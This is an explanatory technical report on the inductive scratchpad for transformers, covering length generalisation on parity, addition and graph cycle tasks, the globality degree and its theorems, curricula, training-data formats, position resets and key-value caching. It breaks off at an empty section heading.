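# The inductive scratchpad: reasoning steps that see only the input and the previous step

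## What is a scratchpad, and what does it mean to generalise to longer problems?

A scratchpad is the working that a language model writes out before its answer, as a pupil writes down the carries in a long addition. An inductive scratchpad is a restricted version in which the model computes each new step from only the question and the previous step. Researchers designed it to address a weakness of transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. A transformer that solves every problem of the lengths it trained on often fails when the same kind of problem is somewhat longer.

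### How a transformer writes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single digits. A decoder-only transformer, the usual design for language models, takes the tokens so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. A scratchpad is useful only because this loop makes what the model has already written part of its input.

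Inside the network each token starts as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes through a stack of layers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, put the usual stack at 12 to 96 layers or more. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information from one position in the text to another. In the simplified form that the textbook starts from, the output at position i is a weighted sum of the vectors up to that point:

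a[i] = α[i,1]·x[1] + α[i,2]·x[2] + … + α[i,i]·x[i]

Here x[j] is the vector at position j, and the weights α add up to 1. Each weight comes from comparing the vectors at positions i and j, so a close match gets a large weight. In the full version, learned matrices first transform the vectors, so training determines what counts as a match.

The sum stops at position i because of a mask, a rule that forces certain weights to zero. The standard mask blocks every token to the right of position i, because those tokens do not exist yet during generation. A mask can block any tokens, including earlier ones, so masking is one way to build an inductive scratchpad.

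Swapping two terms in a weighted sum doesn't change the total, so transformers usually need an extra signal for each token's position. Absolute position embeddings number the positions 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give each number its own vector, which the model combines with the vector of the token at that position. *Position Coupling* (2024) describes the usual method. The model often learns these position vectors in training. If no training text is longer than 100 tokens, the vector for position 101 still has its random initial values, a problem that *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (2024) explains.

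Relative position embeddings encode the distance between two tokens instead of each token's position in the text. A model can then apply a rule such as "attend to the token three places back" anywhere in the text. This only partly solves the problem, because a longer text also contains longer distances. Some models have no position embeddings, and *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) reports a setting in which they do better than models that have them. These models can still get some information about order from the ordinary mask, which lets the fifth token attend to five positions and the fiftieth to fifty.

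### Writing out the working

Much of the research on scratchpads uses two small tasks, parity and multi-digit addition. Parity asks whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. For 0 1 1 0 1 the answer is yes, since there are three. Multi-digit addition asks for the sum of two whole numbers. Both are useful tests because the rule is the same at every length and any part of the input can affect the answer. Flipping any one bit changes the parity, and in 9999 + 1, a carry from the last column changes every digit up to the front.

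A transformer produces each token with one pass through a fixed number of layers, so if it has to answer at once, it can't take longer over a longer sum as a person would. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) suggested that this was at least part of the reason GPT-3 struggled to add numbers of more than three digits, even though it wrote fluent prose. Without changing the network's architecture, they trained models to write out the steps of the school method as text, which they called a scratchpad, before giving the answer.

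In the paper's example, 29 + 57, the scratchpad starts with the problem and a carry of 0. The next line holds the digits still to be added (2 and 5), the 6 already found, and a carry of 1. The line after that has 86 and a carry of 0, and the answer follows.

Nye and colleagues took language models with general training and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on 100,000 additions of up to eight digits. The models had 2 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad solved the task, while those that had to answer directly failed even at the largest size. On sums of nine and ten digits, which were not in the training data, the direct models failed completely, and the scratchpad models got steadily better as model size increased.

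A scratchpad seems to help only if the model writes out the steps when it answers. The researchers tested whether the richer training data, with every carry written out, could explain the improvement by itself. They took models trained with scratchpads, trained them again to answer directly, and found no significant benefit from the earlier training. Scratchpads also helped outside arithmetic. On short synthetic Python programs, a fine-tuned model of about 137 billion parameters predicted the result correctly 41.5% of the time when it traced the execution line by line, against 20% when it answered directly.

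Scratchpads soon came to be called "chain of thought" as well, which is the usual term when a large language model reasons step by step in ordinary prose, often after a prompt with a few worked examples. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses the two terms interchangeably, and any difference between them does not matter for the rest of this report.

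### Short problems in training, long ones in the test

A model with a scratchpad is normally trained by teacher forcing. At every position, it gets the correct text up to that point, including the correct earlier steps, and training raises the probability of the correct next token. In use, the model works from its own output instead, so if it writes a wrong parity at step four, step five starts from the wrong parity.

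Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, warn against confusing these two situations, and give the standard calculation of how errors build up in the second. Suppose the model gets each token wrong with probability ε when everything before it is right. The chance that all L tokens of an answer are right is then about (1 − ε)^L, which is roughly 13% for a 1% error rate and 200 tokens. So even a model whose single steps are equally reliable at every length will lose accuracy on long problems, though the decline should be smooth and a smaller ε should delay it.

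Researchers usually test a model on new problems from the same source as its training data, and its score on these is its in-distribution accuracy. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is accuracy on problems from a different source. Length generalisation is OOD generalisation to problems that are longer than the training problems or need more steps.

A problem can require more steps without having a longer input. Anil and colleagues treat a problem as an initial state plus a series of transformations, and define its length as the number of transformations. In parity, the state is the parity of the bits read so far, and only a 1 changes it, so a problem's length is the number of 1s. In one experiment, they kept every string at 30 bits and varied only the number of 1s, from 10 to 20 in training and from 1 to 30 in the test. Accuracy was 100% inside the training range and no better than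 guessing outside it. Unfamiliar positions can't explain the failure, because all the strings had the same number of bits. The models had apparently learned to count the 1s all at once and turn the count into an answer, a shortcut that doesn't extend to counts outside the training data.

Those models had no scratchpad, and making them larger did not help. When Anil and colleagues trained versions of Google's LaMDA model with 244 million and 64 billion parameters on strings of 10 to 21 bits and tested them on strings of up to 40, both failed in much the same way.

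Fine-tuning with a scratchpad improved performance on longer strings only a little, even though having to write the parity after every bit should stop the model from using the shortcut. Anil and colleagues tested two possible causes, unfamiliar positions and the special token that marks the end of a text. They padded inputs and scratchpads to a constant length so that the relevant bit was always at a familiar distance. This helped, but a large gap remained between performance on shorter and longer strings.

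The place where the errors occurred is more informative, I think it is fair to say, than the overall score.

When the string was too long, the models made mistakes in the first few steps, which they performed correctly on shorter strings. Accumulating errors cannot explain such early mistakes. The longer input made individual steps fail, and Anil and colleagues attribute this mainly to distractors, the extra bits in the input that kept attention from picking out the right one.

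This is somewhat at odds with the progress that Nye and colleagues reported on addition, but they tested only one or two digits beyond the training range, and Anil and colleagues call those gains modest. Prompting worked better than fine-tuning. When the prompt contained a few short worked examples that presented parity as a story about coin flips, a LaMDA model with 128 billion parameters could follow the same template for up to 20 flips with accuracy well above chance.

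Four years later the problem is smaller but still there. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) cites failures on longer chains of thought in algorithmic, logical and planning tasks, and reproduces one on parity. The researchers trained transformers with 25 million parameters on sequences up to length 30 and tested them up to length 60. With an ordinary step-by-step format, the models failed beyond the training range. They generalised to double the length with a format that starts from "even" and adds an entry only when the parity changes, which happens at each 1. For the input 1101, that format reads even, odd, even, odd. The model can tell when to stop by comparing the number of entries with the number of 1s, so it never has to find the next bit. The published curves make the method look somewhat better than it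 is, because they show only the three best training runs, which the researchers chose partly by accuracy on longer problems. Still, whether the same network generalised depended on how the steps were written.

Position embeddings have not solved length generalisation. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) trained small transformers without a scratchpad, in three sizes and with nine ways of encoding position, and no encoding worked for every task. The models failed at parity even at the lengths they were trained on. Large language models do much better when they can write out their reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to size 128, though not binary addition. With reasoning switched off, none of the five language models in the comparison solved parity at that size. These results are little evidence of length generalisation in the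 strict sense, because outsiders do not know which lengths GPT-5 saw in training. This is a good reason to study small models, since the experimenter can choose every training example.

### Only the last step

For the earlier string 0 1 1 0 1, the running parities are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. The final parity depends only on the last bit, 1, and the parity before it, 0. It doesn't matter that the parity was 1 three steps earlier. A process like this is called memoryless, or Markovian, because the past affects the next step only through the current state. The addition scratchpad of Nye and colleagues has the same property, since each line contains the remaining digits, the result so far and the carry. In an ordinary scratchpad, however, all the older steps stay visible, and the model can attend to them whether they help or not.

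*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) turned this property of the task into a restriction on the model. In its inductive scratchpad, the model writes each new state using only the question and the previous state. Each state therefore has to contain everything from earlier steps that the next step needs. For parity, storing only "odd" would not be enough, because the model must also know which bit comes next.

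Abbe and colleagues at Apple and EPFL published the proposal in the main track of the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2024. They reported that small transformers using this format solved parity and addition problems much longer than those in their training data.

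## Why do transformers need intermediate steps, and which steps are enough?

Abbe and colleagues arrived at the inductive scratchpad by first asking what a transformer can learn if it has to answer without intermediate steps. They think it struggles when small parts of the input give no information about the answer, and that intermediate steps help if each one depends on only a few tokens. They proved the first claim for one family of problems and conjectured the general rule.

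### The cycle task

A model might read a list of facts such as "task 1 has priority over task 2" and have to decide whether task 3 has priority over task 5. The facts form a directed graph, in which each task is a node and each fact is an arrow, or edge. The answer is yes if a path of arrows leads from task 3 to task 5.

The cycle task is a controlled version of this problem. Each example gives a graph with 2n nodes and 2n edges and asks whether a path connects two of the nodes. In half of the examples, the edges form a single cycle and the two nodes are n steps apart, so the answer is yes. In the other half, the edges form two cycles of n nodes each, with one of the two nodes in each cycle, so the answer is no. With n = 3, the input might list the edges a→x, m→y, q→a, t→m, y→t and x→q, and ask whether a path leads from a to t. The edges from a lead to x, then to q, then back to a, so t is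 in the other cycle and the answer is no.

Any n − 1 of the edges give no information about the answer. A complete cycle and a path between the two nodes in the question each have at least n edges, so a smaller selection contains only pieces of path. Because the node names are random, the same pieces turn up equally often in both kinds of graph. Even n edges rarely help. For n = 7, there are 3,432 ways to choose 7 of the 14 edges. Only 2 of these form a whole cycle in a two-cycle graph, and only 14 form an unbroken path in a one-cycle graph. Counting the edges at each node doesn't help either, because every node has exactly one edge in and one edge out.

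Abbe and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers with about 10, 25 and 85 million parameters on 512 new examples per iteration. The number of iterations needed to reach 95% accuracy grew roughly exponentially with n. From n = 7 (a graph of 14 nodes) on, the 10-million-parameter model failed to learn the task within 100,000 iterations, or more than 51 million examples.

### A shortcut on random graphs

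Transformers seem to do much better on ordinary random graphs. Abbe and colleagues trained a model on random graphs with 24 nodes and 24 edges. Half of the questions were about pairs of unconnected nodes, and half were about pairs one to four steps apart. After about 2,000 iterations, the model answered about 80% of the questions correctly, including all of those about connected pairs and about 60% of those about unconnected pairs.

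The researchers then tested the model on graphs that consisted entirely of separate cycles. These graphs also had 24 nodes and 24 edges, and the connected pairs were only two, three or four steps apart, so a model that followed paths should have done well. But accuracy fell to 50% because the model answered "connected" every time.

The model had apparently learned to look at node degrees, the numbers of edges into and out of each node. One degree-based rule gives "not connected" if no edge leaves the starting node or no edge enters the target, and "connected" otherwise. This rule is right about 82% of the time on the random graphs, and it gives "not connected" in almost every case where the model did. In a graph made of cycles, every node has an edge in and an edge out, so the rule always gives "connected".

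Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, found the same kind of failure in two-layer transformers that received each graph as a table of links. The models were almost perfect on random graphs of 20 nodes, but almost always made at least one mistake on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains. The researchers proved that a simplified transformer with L layers and no negative weights can reliably handle distances of at most 3^L steps. Connected pairs that are farther apart push training towards the degree shortcut, because path-following cannot reach them and the shortcut often gets them right. When the researchers removed graphs with such pairs from the training data, ordinary two-layer transformers learned to handle the chains.

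So a transformer can learn to follow paths without writing out intermediate steps, given the right examples. This also makes lack of depth an unlikely reason for the failure on the cycle task. Abbe and colleagues' small model had six layers, and 3^6 is 729, far more than the 7 steps it needed. The comparison is rough, because that model read the edges as text and had a different architecture.

### The globality degree

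The globality degree is a measure of how many tokens a model has to combine before it gets any usable hint of the answer. Abbe and colleagues define it for a distribution D of problems, each with an input X of n tokens and an answer Y:

glob(D) = the smallest k for which some set S of k positions satisfies I(X[S], P̂; Y) = n^(−O(1))

X[S] stands for the tokens at the positions in S. P̂ is the histogram of the input, which counts how often each token occurs but ignores position. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another and is zero when the two are unrelated. The right-hand side means the information may shrink as the input length n grows, but no faster than 1/n^c for some fixed number c. With n = 100 and c = 2, one ten-thousandth of a bit would be enough. An amount like 2^(−n) would be too little, since a model would need exponentially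 many examples to detect it.

The definition of globality degree includes the histogram because a transformer can compute it with almost no extra work. Attention takes a weighted sum, which ignores order, so token counts are natural for the model to learn from. In random graphs, the counts show how often each node's name occurs, and therefore how many edges the node has. The histogram and the two nodes in the question already give a hint about the answer, so the globality degree is low. In the cycle task, it is at least n.

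Lotfi, Fini and colleagues (2024), who extended the measure to images in *Chain-of-Sketch*, stress that a task can have a low globality degree even when the answer depends on the whole input, as long as a few pieces of the input allow a better guess than chance. They expect the difficulty of learning to grow like n^k/α, where k is the globality degree and α is the amount of information that the k pieces provide.

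Abbe and colleagues conjecture (Conjecture 1) that a transformer of polynomial size (size bounded by a fixed power of n) that starts from random weights can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the globality degree stays constant as n grows. The improvement over guessing may be as small as 1/n^c, which is known as weak learning. The conjecture excludes some input distributions, such as those in which one input is so common that a model could memorise it.

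Low globality is a weak guarantee that a transformer will learn a task at practical sizes. The parity of a whole string depends only on the number of 1s, which the histogram contains, so Abbe and colleagues expect that some transformer of this kind can learn it. But small transformers often fail, as those of Altabaa and colleagues did. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), models trained to predict only the final answer got 66% right on 8 bits and did no better than chance on longer strings. These failures are a reason to trust the "only if" half of the conjecture more than the "if" half. They don't refute it, because it is about what happens as n grows and allows for a favourable set-up, such as one with very small position embeddings.

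### A proof for one version of the task

Theorem 1 proves the "only if" half for a variant of the cycle task. The graph is one cycle of 3n nodes with probability 2/3, and otherwise three cycles of n nodes each. The nodes are named a0, b0, c0, a1, b1, c1 and so on. The input lists the edges in blocks, each connecting the three nodes with one number to the three with the next number. The final block connects back to a0, b0 and c0, and the model must decide whether these three nodes are on the same cycle.

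The theorem assumes random initial weights, random position embeddings and bidirectional attention, in which every token can attend to every other. It also assumes training by gradient descent on the average loss over all possible inputs, for a polynomial number of steps and with limited precision or some noise. Under these assumptions, Abbe and colleagues proved that the network fails even at weak learning. It does essentially no better than always answering "same cycle", which is right two thirds of the time.

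The proof rearranges the blocks. Each block permutes three tracks, so a trip around the graph applies n permutations in a row. If every track ends where it began, there are three cycles. The order of the permutations matters, because swapping the first two tracks and then rotating all three gives a different result from rotating first.

We can define many alternative tasks with the same inputs, where the correct answer comes from exchanging some neighbouring blocks before making the trip. Because the position embeddings are random and attention runs in both directions, the untrained network doesn't favour the true order of the blocks. Every alternative should therefore be exactly as hard for the network as the original. Yet the answers to different alternatives are almost uncorrelated, with an average squared correlation of at most 8·2^(−n/3) for two alternatives chosen at random.

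So whatever the network computes at a given moment is almost uncorrelated with the answers to a typical alternative. The gradient, which determines how training changes each weight, is then almost the same as it would be if the answers were random. The difference shrinks exponentially with n, so after a polynomial number of steps the network is practically where training on random answers would have left it.

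The theorem does not strictly cover the models in the experiments, which had learned position embeddings and the usual mask that hides later tokens. Abbe and colleagues expect that such a mask, or well-chosen position embeddings, could make some tasks with higher globality learnable. The failures in the experiments therefore support the conjecture independently of the theorem.

### What a transformer can express and what it can learn

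A transformer can express a function if some setting of its weights computes it, and it can learn the function if training finds such a setting. The theorem is about learning, and the limits on expression are much looser. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only functions in a class called TC⁰, and most theorists believe that graph connectivity is outside this class. But a transformer can compute connectivity if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length, so doubling the length requires only a fixed number of extra layers.

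Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, proved that for a related problem there is a wide gap between what a transformer can express and what it can feasibly learn. The model has to apply k permutations of N objects given in the input, alternating with k hidden permutations that it must work out from the training examples. About log₂ k layers are enough to express the solution, but if every training example has the full k rounds, the number of examples or the computing time has to grow exponentially with k. This holds for any method that learns only from averages over examples, a standard model of gradient descent.

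Adding easier examples to the training data removes the obstacle. Wang and colleagues proved that gradient descent can learn the task from a polynomial number of examples if the data include problems with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k rounds, either in order of difficulty or mixed together. One layer learns a single round, the next combines two rounds, and each further layer doubles the number again. In their experiment, an ordinary transformer failed when trained only on four-round problems but succeeded when the data also included one-round and two-round problems.

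The cycle task behaves similarly. Abbe and colleagues trained a model on an even mixture of sizes from n = 2 to n = 7. It learned the sizes in order and began to beat chance at n = 7 within 30,000 iterations, whereas a model trained only on n = 7 had made no progress after 100,000. With a curriculum that added a larger size whenever the model reached 95% accuracy, the model reached high accuracy slightly sooner. A curriculum that also dropped the old sizes was faster still, but the model forgot the smaller problems.

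None of this contradicts the conjecture, since adding easy problems lowers the globality degree of the training data. It shows that the barrier is a property of the whole training distribution, not of an individual graph with 14 nodes. But the conjecture doesn't explain why a model would go on from the small graphs to the large ones, since weak learning on the mixture requires only some success on the small graphs. Explaining that step requires an argument like that of Wang and colleagues.

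### Scratchpads that only the final answer can correct

A model might work out useful intermediate steps by itself. In an agnostic scratchpad, it can write anything, and training scores only the final answer. Abbe and colleagues argue that this is often the realistic case, because someone who could easily produce the correct steps for every example would have little need for a model to write them.

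Conjecture 2 is that, even with an agnostic scratchpad, a transformer of the same kind can learn efficiently only if the globality degree is constant. Theorem 2 proves that such a transformer cannot efficiently learn the three-track task with a scratchpad of any polynomial length. The proof is nearly the same as before. The scratchpad gives the network more memory and computation, but training can identify useful notes only by comparing the final answers they lead to. Whatever the network writes, those answers are almost uncorrelated with the correct ones, so no note looks better than any other.

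This can be true even though developers train language models to reason by reinforcement learning with a reward only for the right final answer. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) help to explain why in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*. They studied a task in which the input describes two separate chains of nodes and the model has to name the last node of the chain that contains a given starting node. They proved that a reward on the final answer is enough to teach a one-layer transformer to walk along the chain, node by node, provided that some of the starting nodes are close to the end. If every example starts far from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes even after a training time exponential in the length of the chain.

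A similar effect appeared in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, on systems of arithmetic equations. On test problems of difficulty 15, training only on problems of that difficulty gave 52.9% accuracy. An even mixture of difficulties 1 to 15 gave 96.2%, and a mixture that stopped at 10 still gave 91.6%.

Both Qwen and the transformer in the proof start with some relevant ability. The proof assumes that the model is already slightly more likely to step forwards along the chain than backwards. Theorem 2 assumes random initial weights and problems of a single difficulty, so it is not evidence that reinforcement learning on a pretrained model must fail.

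### Scratchpads with the right steps

An educated scratchpad comes with correct steps, which serve as training targets. To predict which steps are easy enough, Abbe and colleagues extended the globality degree to text that a model writes one token at a time. If the scratchpad tokens are Y[1] to Y[m], the autoregressive globality degree is the smallest k such that, for every t, some set S[t] of at most k positions satisfies

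I((X, Y[<t])[S[t]], P̂; Y[t]) = n^(−O(1))

Here Y[<t] is the scratchpad tokens before token t, and P̂ now counts tokens in both the input and those earlier steps. Each new token must be partly predictable from at most k tokens of the question and the scratchpad so far. The measure is mainly useful when a weak hint about a step is enough for the model to fully learn that step with further training.

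Parity is the simplest example. Suppose that the answer is the parity of k particular bits out of n, with k no more than n/2. If the bits are written as +1 and −1, the parity is their product, x[1]·x[2]·…·x[k]. Any k − 1 of these bits leave the product completely undecided, and the histogram doesn't help because it also counts the irrelevant bits, so the globality degree is k. Now let the scratchpad contain the running products:

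y[1] = x[1], y[2] = y[1]·x[2], …, y[k] = y[k−1]·x[k]

Each step needs only the previous product and one new bit, so the globality degree falls from k to 2.

Learning the parity of many bits takes far fewer training steps with a scratchpad. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture that fully connected networks need at least on the order of n^(k−1) gradient steps to learn the parity of k out of n bits. With 400 bits, that is about 400 steps for k = 2 and 400^199 for k = 200. With the running products in the scratchpad, Abbe and colleagues' small transformers learned the parity of the first half of the input at every size tested, up to 200 bits out of 400. The number of iterations varied between random seeds but was always low.

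For the cycle task, the scratchpad traces the path from the starting node. In the example with n = 3, the model writes a, x, q, a and then the answer 0, because the path returned to a without reaching t. The globality degree is 3 for a graph of any size. The three tokens are the current node and the two ends of one listed edge. That edge starts at the current node about one time in 2n, and its other end is then the next node. That is often enough to satisfy the definition. A transformer with this scratchpad learned the cycle task easily as n grew.

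Theoretical work from outside the original group also supports supervising the steps. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) studied the parity of an unknown set of bits. They proved that without intermediate targets, no method that relies on slightly inaccurate gradients can be sure of learning it in polynomially many steps. With the correct intermediate parities and teacher forcing, a one-layer transformer learned it in a single gradient update. However, they had built the network for this task, with a fixed component that turns the average of two bits into their parity, so training only had to find which two tokens to combine at each step.

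Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, took a different approach to parity and bounded the error on new examples. Their bound grows linearly with the number of bits when the model uses chain of thought and exponentially when it doesn't. This is weaker evidence than a proof that transformers fail without chain of thought, because the error can be small even when its upper bound is large. The bound also assumes that training finds a solution at least as simple, in a technical sense, as one the researchers constructed by hand.

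Several results from 2026 suggest that the training signal matters more for parity than writing out the steps. In *Ceiling of a Task*, transformers that wrote no steps but had the running results as extra targets during training solved parity in 15 of 18 runs. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a hidden parity from supervised steps and then give the answer in a single step. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) has a similar proof for a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of bits. A model can therefore need steps to learn a function but not to compute it afterwards. This won't hold for every task. Ran-Milo and colleagues show, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no transformer of fixed depth can always find the end of a chain in one step, so the model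 has to write out steps for that task.

The globality degree describes how hard it is to learn from a given distribution of problems, but not whether the trained model can solve longer ones. The path-tracing scratchpad has a globality degree of 3 at every length, yet the model that learned the cycle task with it failed when the path was longer than in training.

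## How does an inductive scratchpad work in practice?

At the twelfth step of a path, an ordinary scratchpad has eleven earlier nodes between the question and the next node, and a model trained only on shorter paths has never processed a text with that many. In an inductive scratchpad, each step depends only on the question and the previous step, so the twelfth step has the same form as the second.

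### One rule for every step

Abbe and colleagues call a task inductive if one function g produces every state from the question Q and the previous state:

s[1] = g(Q, ∅), s[2] = g(Q, s[1]), …, s[k] = g(Q, s[k−1])

The symbol ∅ means there is no previous state yet. The transition function g is the same at every step and does not receive the step number, so if the next step depends on how much has been done, the state must record that progress.

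A loop in a computer program has the same structure. The question corresponds to the input data, the state to the current values of the variables, and g to the body of the loop. Many standard algorithms work this way, including searches for the shortest path in a graph, gradient descent and the arithmetic methods taught in school.

The state determines when the process stops, so the number of steps k isn't set in advance. In a transformer, the model writes an end token as part of the last state. Because g always gives the same output for the same input, a process that returned to an earlier state would repeat itself forever. Each state therefore needs something that changes from step to step, such as a pointer that moves along the input.

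Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, a later method for erasing parts of a scratchpad, give a precise account of what a state must contain. They treat a state as a shortened version of the text so far, and set three conditions:

- The next token is the same whether the model computes it from the full text or from the state.
- If two texts have the same state, they still have the same state after the same continuation.
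- Shortening a state a second time leaves it unchanged.

Together, the conditions guarantee that the state determines everything that comes later. In an inductive scratchpad, the question also stays visible, so the state only needs to contain information that isn't in the question.

### The token format

The format adds two special tokens to the vocabulary. START separates the question from the states, and # separates one state from the next. With END for the usual token that ends a text, a complete example has this form:

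Q START s[1] # s[2] # … # s[k] END

When the model writes s[i+1], it should behave as if the text before that state were only Q START s[i] #. Each token in s[i+1] can still depend on the tokens before it in that state.

At every step, the model can attend to everything before START. Usually this is just the question, but it can also include working that all the states need, which saves copying it into each one. For example, in one of Abbe and colleagues' two formats for addition, the scratchpad begins with a string of random filler characters before START. Their other addition format has no START token, so the question counts as a state, and the model can attend to it only while generating the next state.

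The cycle task shows how little a state may need. For the earlier example, which asks whether a path leads from a to t, the inductive scratchpad is

START a # x # q # a;0 END

Each state names only the current node. To continue from q, the model finds the edge from q to a in the question. The question also names a as the starting node, so the model can tell that the path has returned to its start without a list of the nodes it has visited.

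The special tokens also limit where the restriction applies. In a text without START, attention works as usual. Abbe and colleagues therefore expect that developers could add the format to an ordinary language model without changing how it handles other text.

### Parity, state by state

Parity needs a larger state, because the model has to keep track of its place in the input. Abbe and colleagues place the bits in a longer row of positions and leave random gaps between them. Their example has six bits in 12 positions, with underscores for the blanks:

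`_01_10_0__1_`

Counting from 0, the bits 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1 are at positions 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 10. Each state contains a pointer to one of these positions, the bit at that position and the parity of all the bits so far, where 1 means odd.

| State | Pointer | Bit | Parity so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| s[1] | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| s[2] | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| s[3] | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| s[4] | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| s[5] | 7 | 0 | 0 |
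| s[6] | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| s[7] | 12 | blank | 1, then END |

The model writes s[3] using only the question and s[2], which is "pointer 2, bit 1, parity 1". It first looks for the next bit after position 2. Position 3 is blank, so the new pointer is 4. It then looks up the bit at position 4, which is 1, and combines it with the old parity, 1, to get the new parity, 0. The order within the state matters because finding the bit requires the pointer, and updating the parity requires the bit.

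After s[6], no bits remain. The model moves the pointer to 12, one place past the end of the input, writes a blank instead of a bit, copies the parity and ends the text. The answer is 1, which is correct because the input contains three 1s. An input of n bits always takes n + 1 states.

States s[4] and s[5] both have bit 0 and parity 0, so only the pointer tells them apart.

Random gaps in the input spread even a few bits over the whole row, so training on short inputs also covers the later positions. The models in these experiments needed this because they used learned absolute position embeddings. To look up a bit, a model has to connect the written number 10, for example, with the vector for position 10. If short training inputs always filled the row from the left, the model would never learn these connections for later positions. Abbe and colleagues consider some formatting of this kind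 unavoidable with absolute position embeddings. The inductive scratchpad helps a model take more steps, but it doesn't help the model read a longer input.

### Two ways to arrange the training data

Training must teach the model to write s[i+1] from Q and s[i]. Abbe and colleagues describe two ways to arrange the training text, which can be called splitting and duplicating. Both use teacher forcing.

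Splitting cuts each solution into separate short texts. A solution with three states becomes:

- Q START s[1] #
- Q START s[1] # s[2] #
- Q START s[2] # s[3] END

Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, which is high when the model gives the correct tokens a low probability. A loss mask leaves chosen tokens out of this calculation. In the second and third texts, it leaves out the question and the old state, so that only the new state contributes to the loss.

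Besides preventing double counting, the mask keeps the model from learning a wrong first state. In the third text, s[2] comes directly after START. Without the mask, the model would learn that s[2] can come first, when the first state should always be s[1].

Yang and colleagues prepare their data in much the same way. They cut a long solution into shorter sequences and compute the loss only on the new tokens in each one, a choice they describe as crucial.

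Duplicating keeps the whole solution in one text but includes every state except the last one twice. One copy is a target for the model to learn to write, and the other is the context for the next state. For three states, where t is the number of tokens up to and including START and each state has T tokens with its separator, the arrangement is:

| Tokens | Q START | s[1] # | s[1] # | s[2] # | s[2] # | s[3] END |
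|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts towards the loss | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Attention group | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Number of the first position | 0 | t | t | t + T | t | t + T |

A token can attend to earlier tokens in its own group and to group 0, which contains the question. In group 3, for example, the model learns to write s[3] from s[2] and the question. It cannot attend to s[1], which appears only in groups 1 and 2.

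States appear twice because a mask alone would not fully hide the older ones. If s[2] appeared only once, the model would attend to s[1] while processing it, and the vectors for s[2] would then contain information about s[1]. When the model wrote s[3], it could get that information from s[2], even with s[1] masked. The second copy of s[2] prevents this because the model processes it with only the question in view.

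### Resetting the positions

The last row of the table shows the position reset. The old state always gets the position numbers that directly follow the question, however many states came before it. With splitting, this happens automatically because positions in each short text start at 0, but with duplicating, the software has to assign the numbers.

In the parity example, each character is one token. The question and START take up positions 0 to 12, so the previous state always starts at position 13. Each state takes 7 or 8 tokens, including the brackets around the pointer, a comma and the separator, so no token has a position above 28. In a full scratchpad, the same solution would run to position 63, and every further bit would add 7 or 8 more positions.

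The parity experiments used inputs with 60 positions and trained on at most 30 bits. A full scratchpad in this format would end at around position 300 for 30 bits and around 460 for 50 bits. A model with learned absolute position embeddings would have had no training on the positions in between. With the reset, the highest position is about 76 in both cases.

The inductive scratchpad therefore hides the older states and also prevents new position numbers from appearing when a problem takes more steps. Comparing it with a full scratchpad that has ordinary positions can't separate the effects of these two changes.

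The choice between splitting and duplicating depends mainly on how much text the model can process at once. For the six-bit example, splitting gives seven texts of at most 29 tokens each, and duplicating gives one text of 107 tokens. Splitting therefore suits models with a short context, but it repeats the question for every state. Abbe and colleagues used duplicating and noted that developers can also mix the two.

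### Writing new states

The simplest way to generate new states after training is to delete the older states whenever the model finishes a state s[i], then run the model on Q START s[i] #. Alternatively, the software can keep the full text, mask the older states and reset the positions.

Either method complicates key-value caching, a standard way to speed up generation. In each attention layer, the model computes a key and a value for every token. The key determines how much weight later tokens give the token, and the value is what the token contributes to their weighted sums. In ordinary generation the earlier text never changes, so the software can store the keys and values and reuse them for every new token.

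Stored keys and values remain correct only as long as the text before them stays the same. *KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when someone deletes a passage that a language model has already processed. The entries for text before the passage are still valid, but the entries for text after it are not, because the model computed them with the passage in its context. The only exact fix is to recompute them.

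An inductive scratchpad involves such a deletion at almost every step. For example, s[2] must be deleted before the model writes s[4]. The entries for the question are still valid because the question comes before all the states. The entries for s[3] are wrong because the model computed them while it could attend to s[2], and because it computed them at later positions than s[3] should now have.

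Abbe and colleagues give two solutions. The software can recompute the entries for s[3] with the new positions and only the question in view. Or it can store two versions of each token's entries from the start, one for finishing the current state and one for writing the next. These correspond to the two copies of each state in the training table. s[1] is the only state that needs no correction, because it already directly follows the question and the model had no earlier state to attend to when writing it.

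Yang and colleagues also recompute the entries for the text they keep after erasing. One of their rules, which they compare to tail recursion, keeps the context and replaces the old working with a new version. If the context is the question and the working is a single state, this amounts to an inductive scratchpad. The main difference is that an inductive scratchpad replaces the old state after every new one, while their model learns when to erase by writing special tokens and can nest one piece of working inside another.

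### What old keys and values can carry

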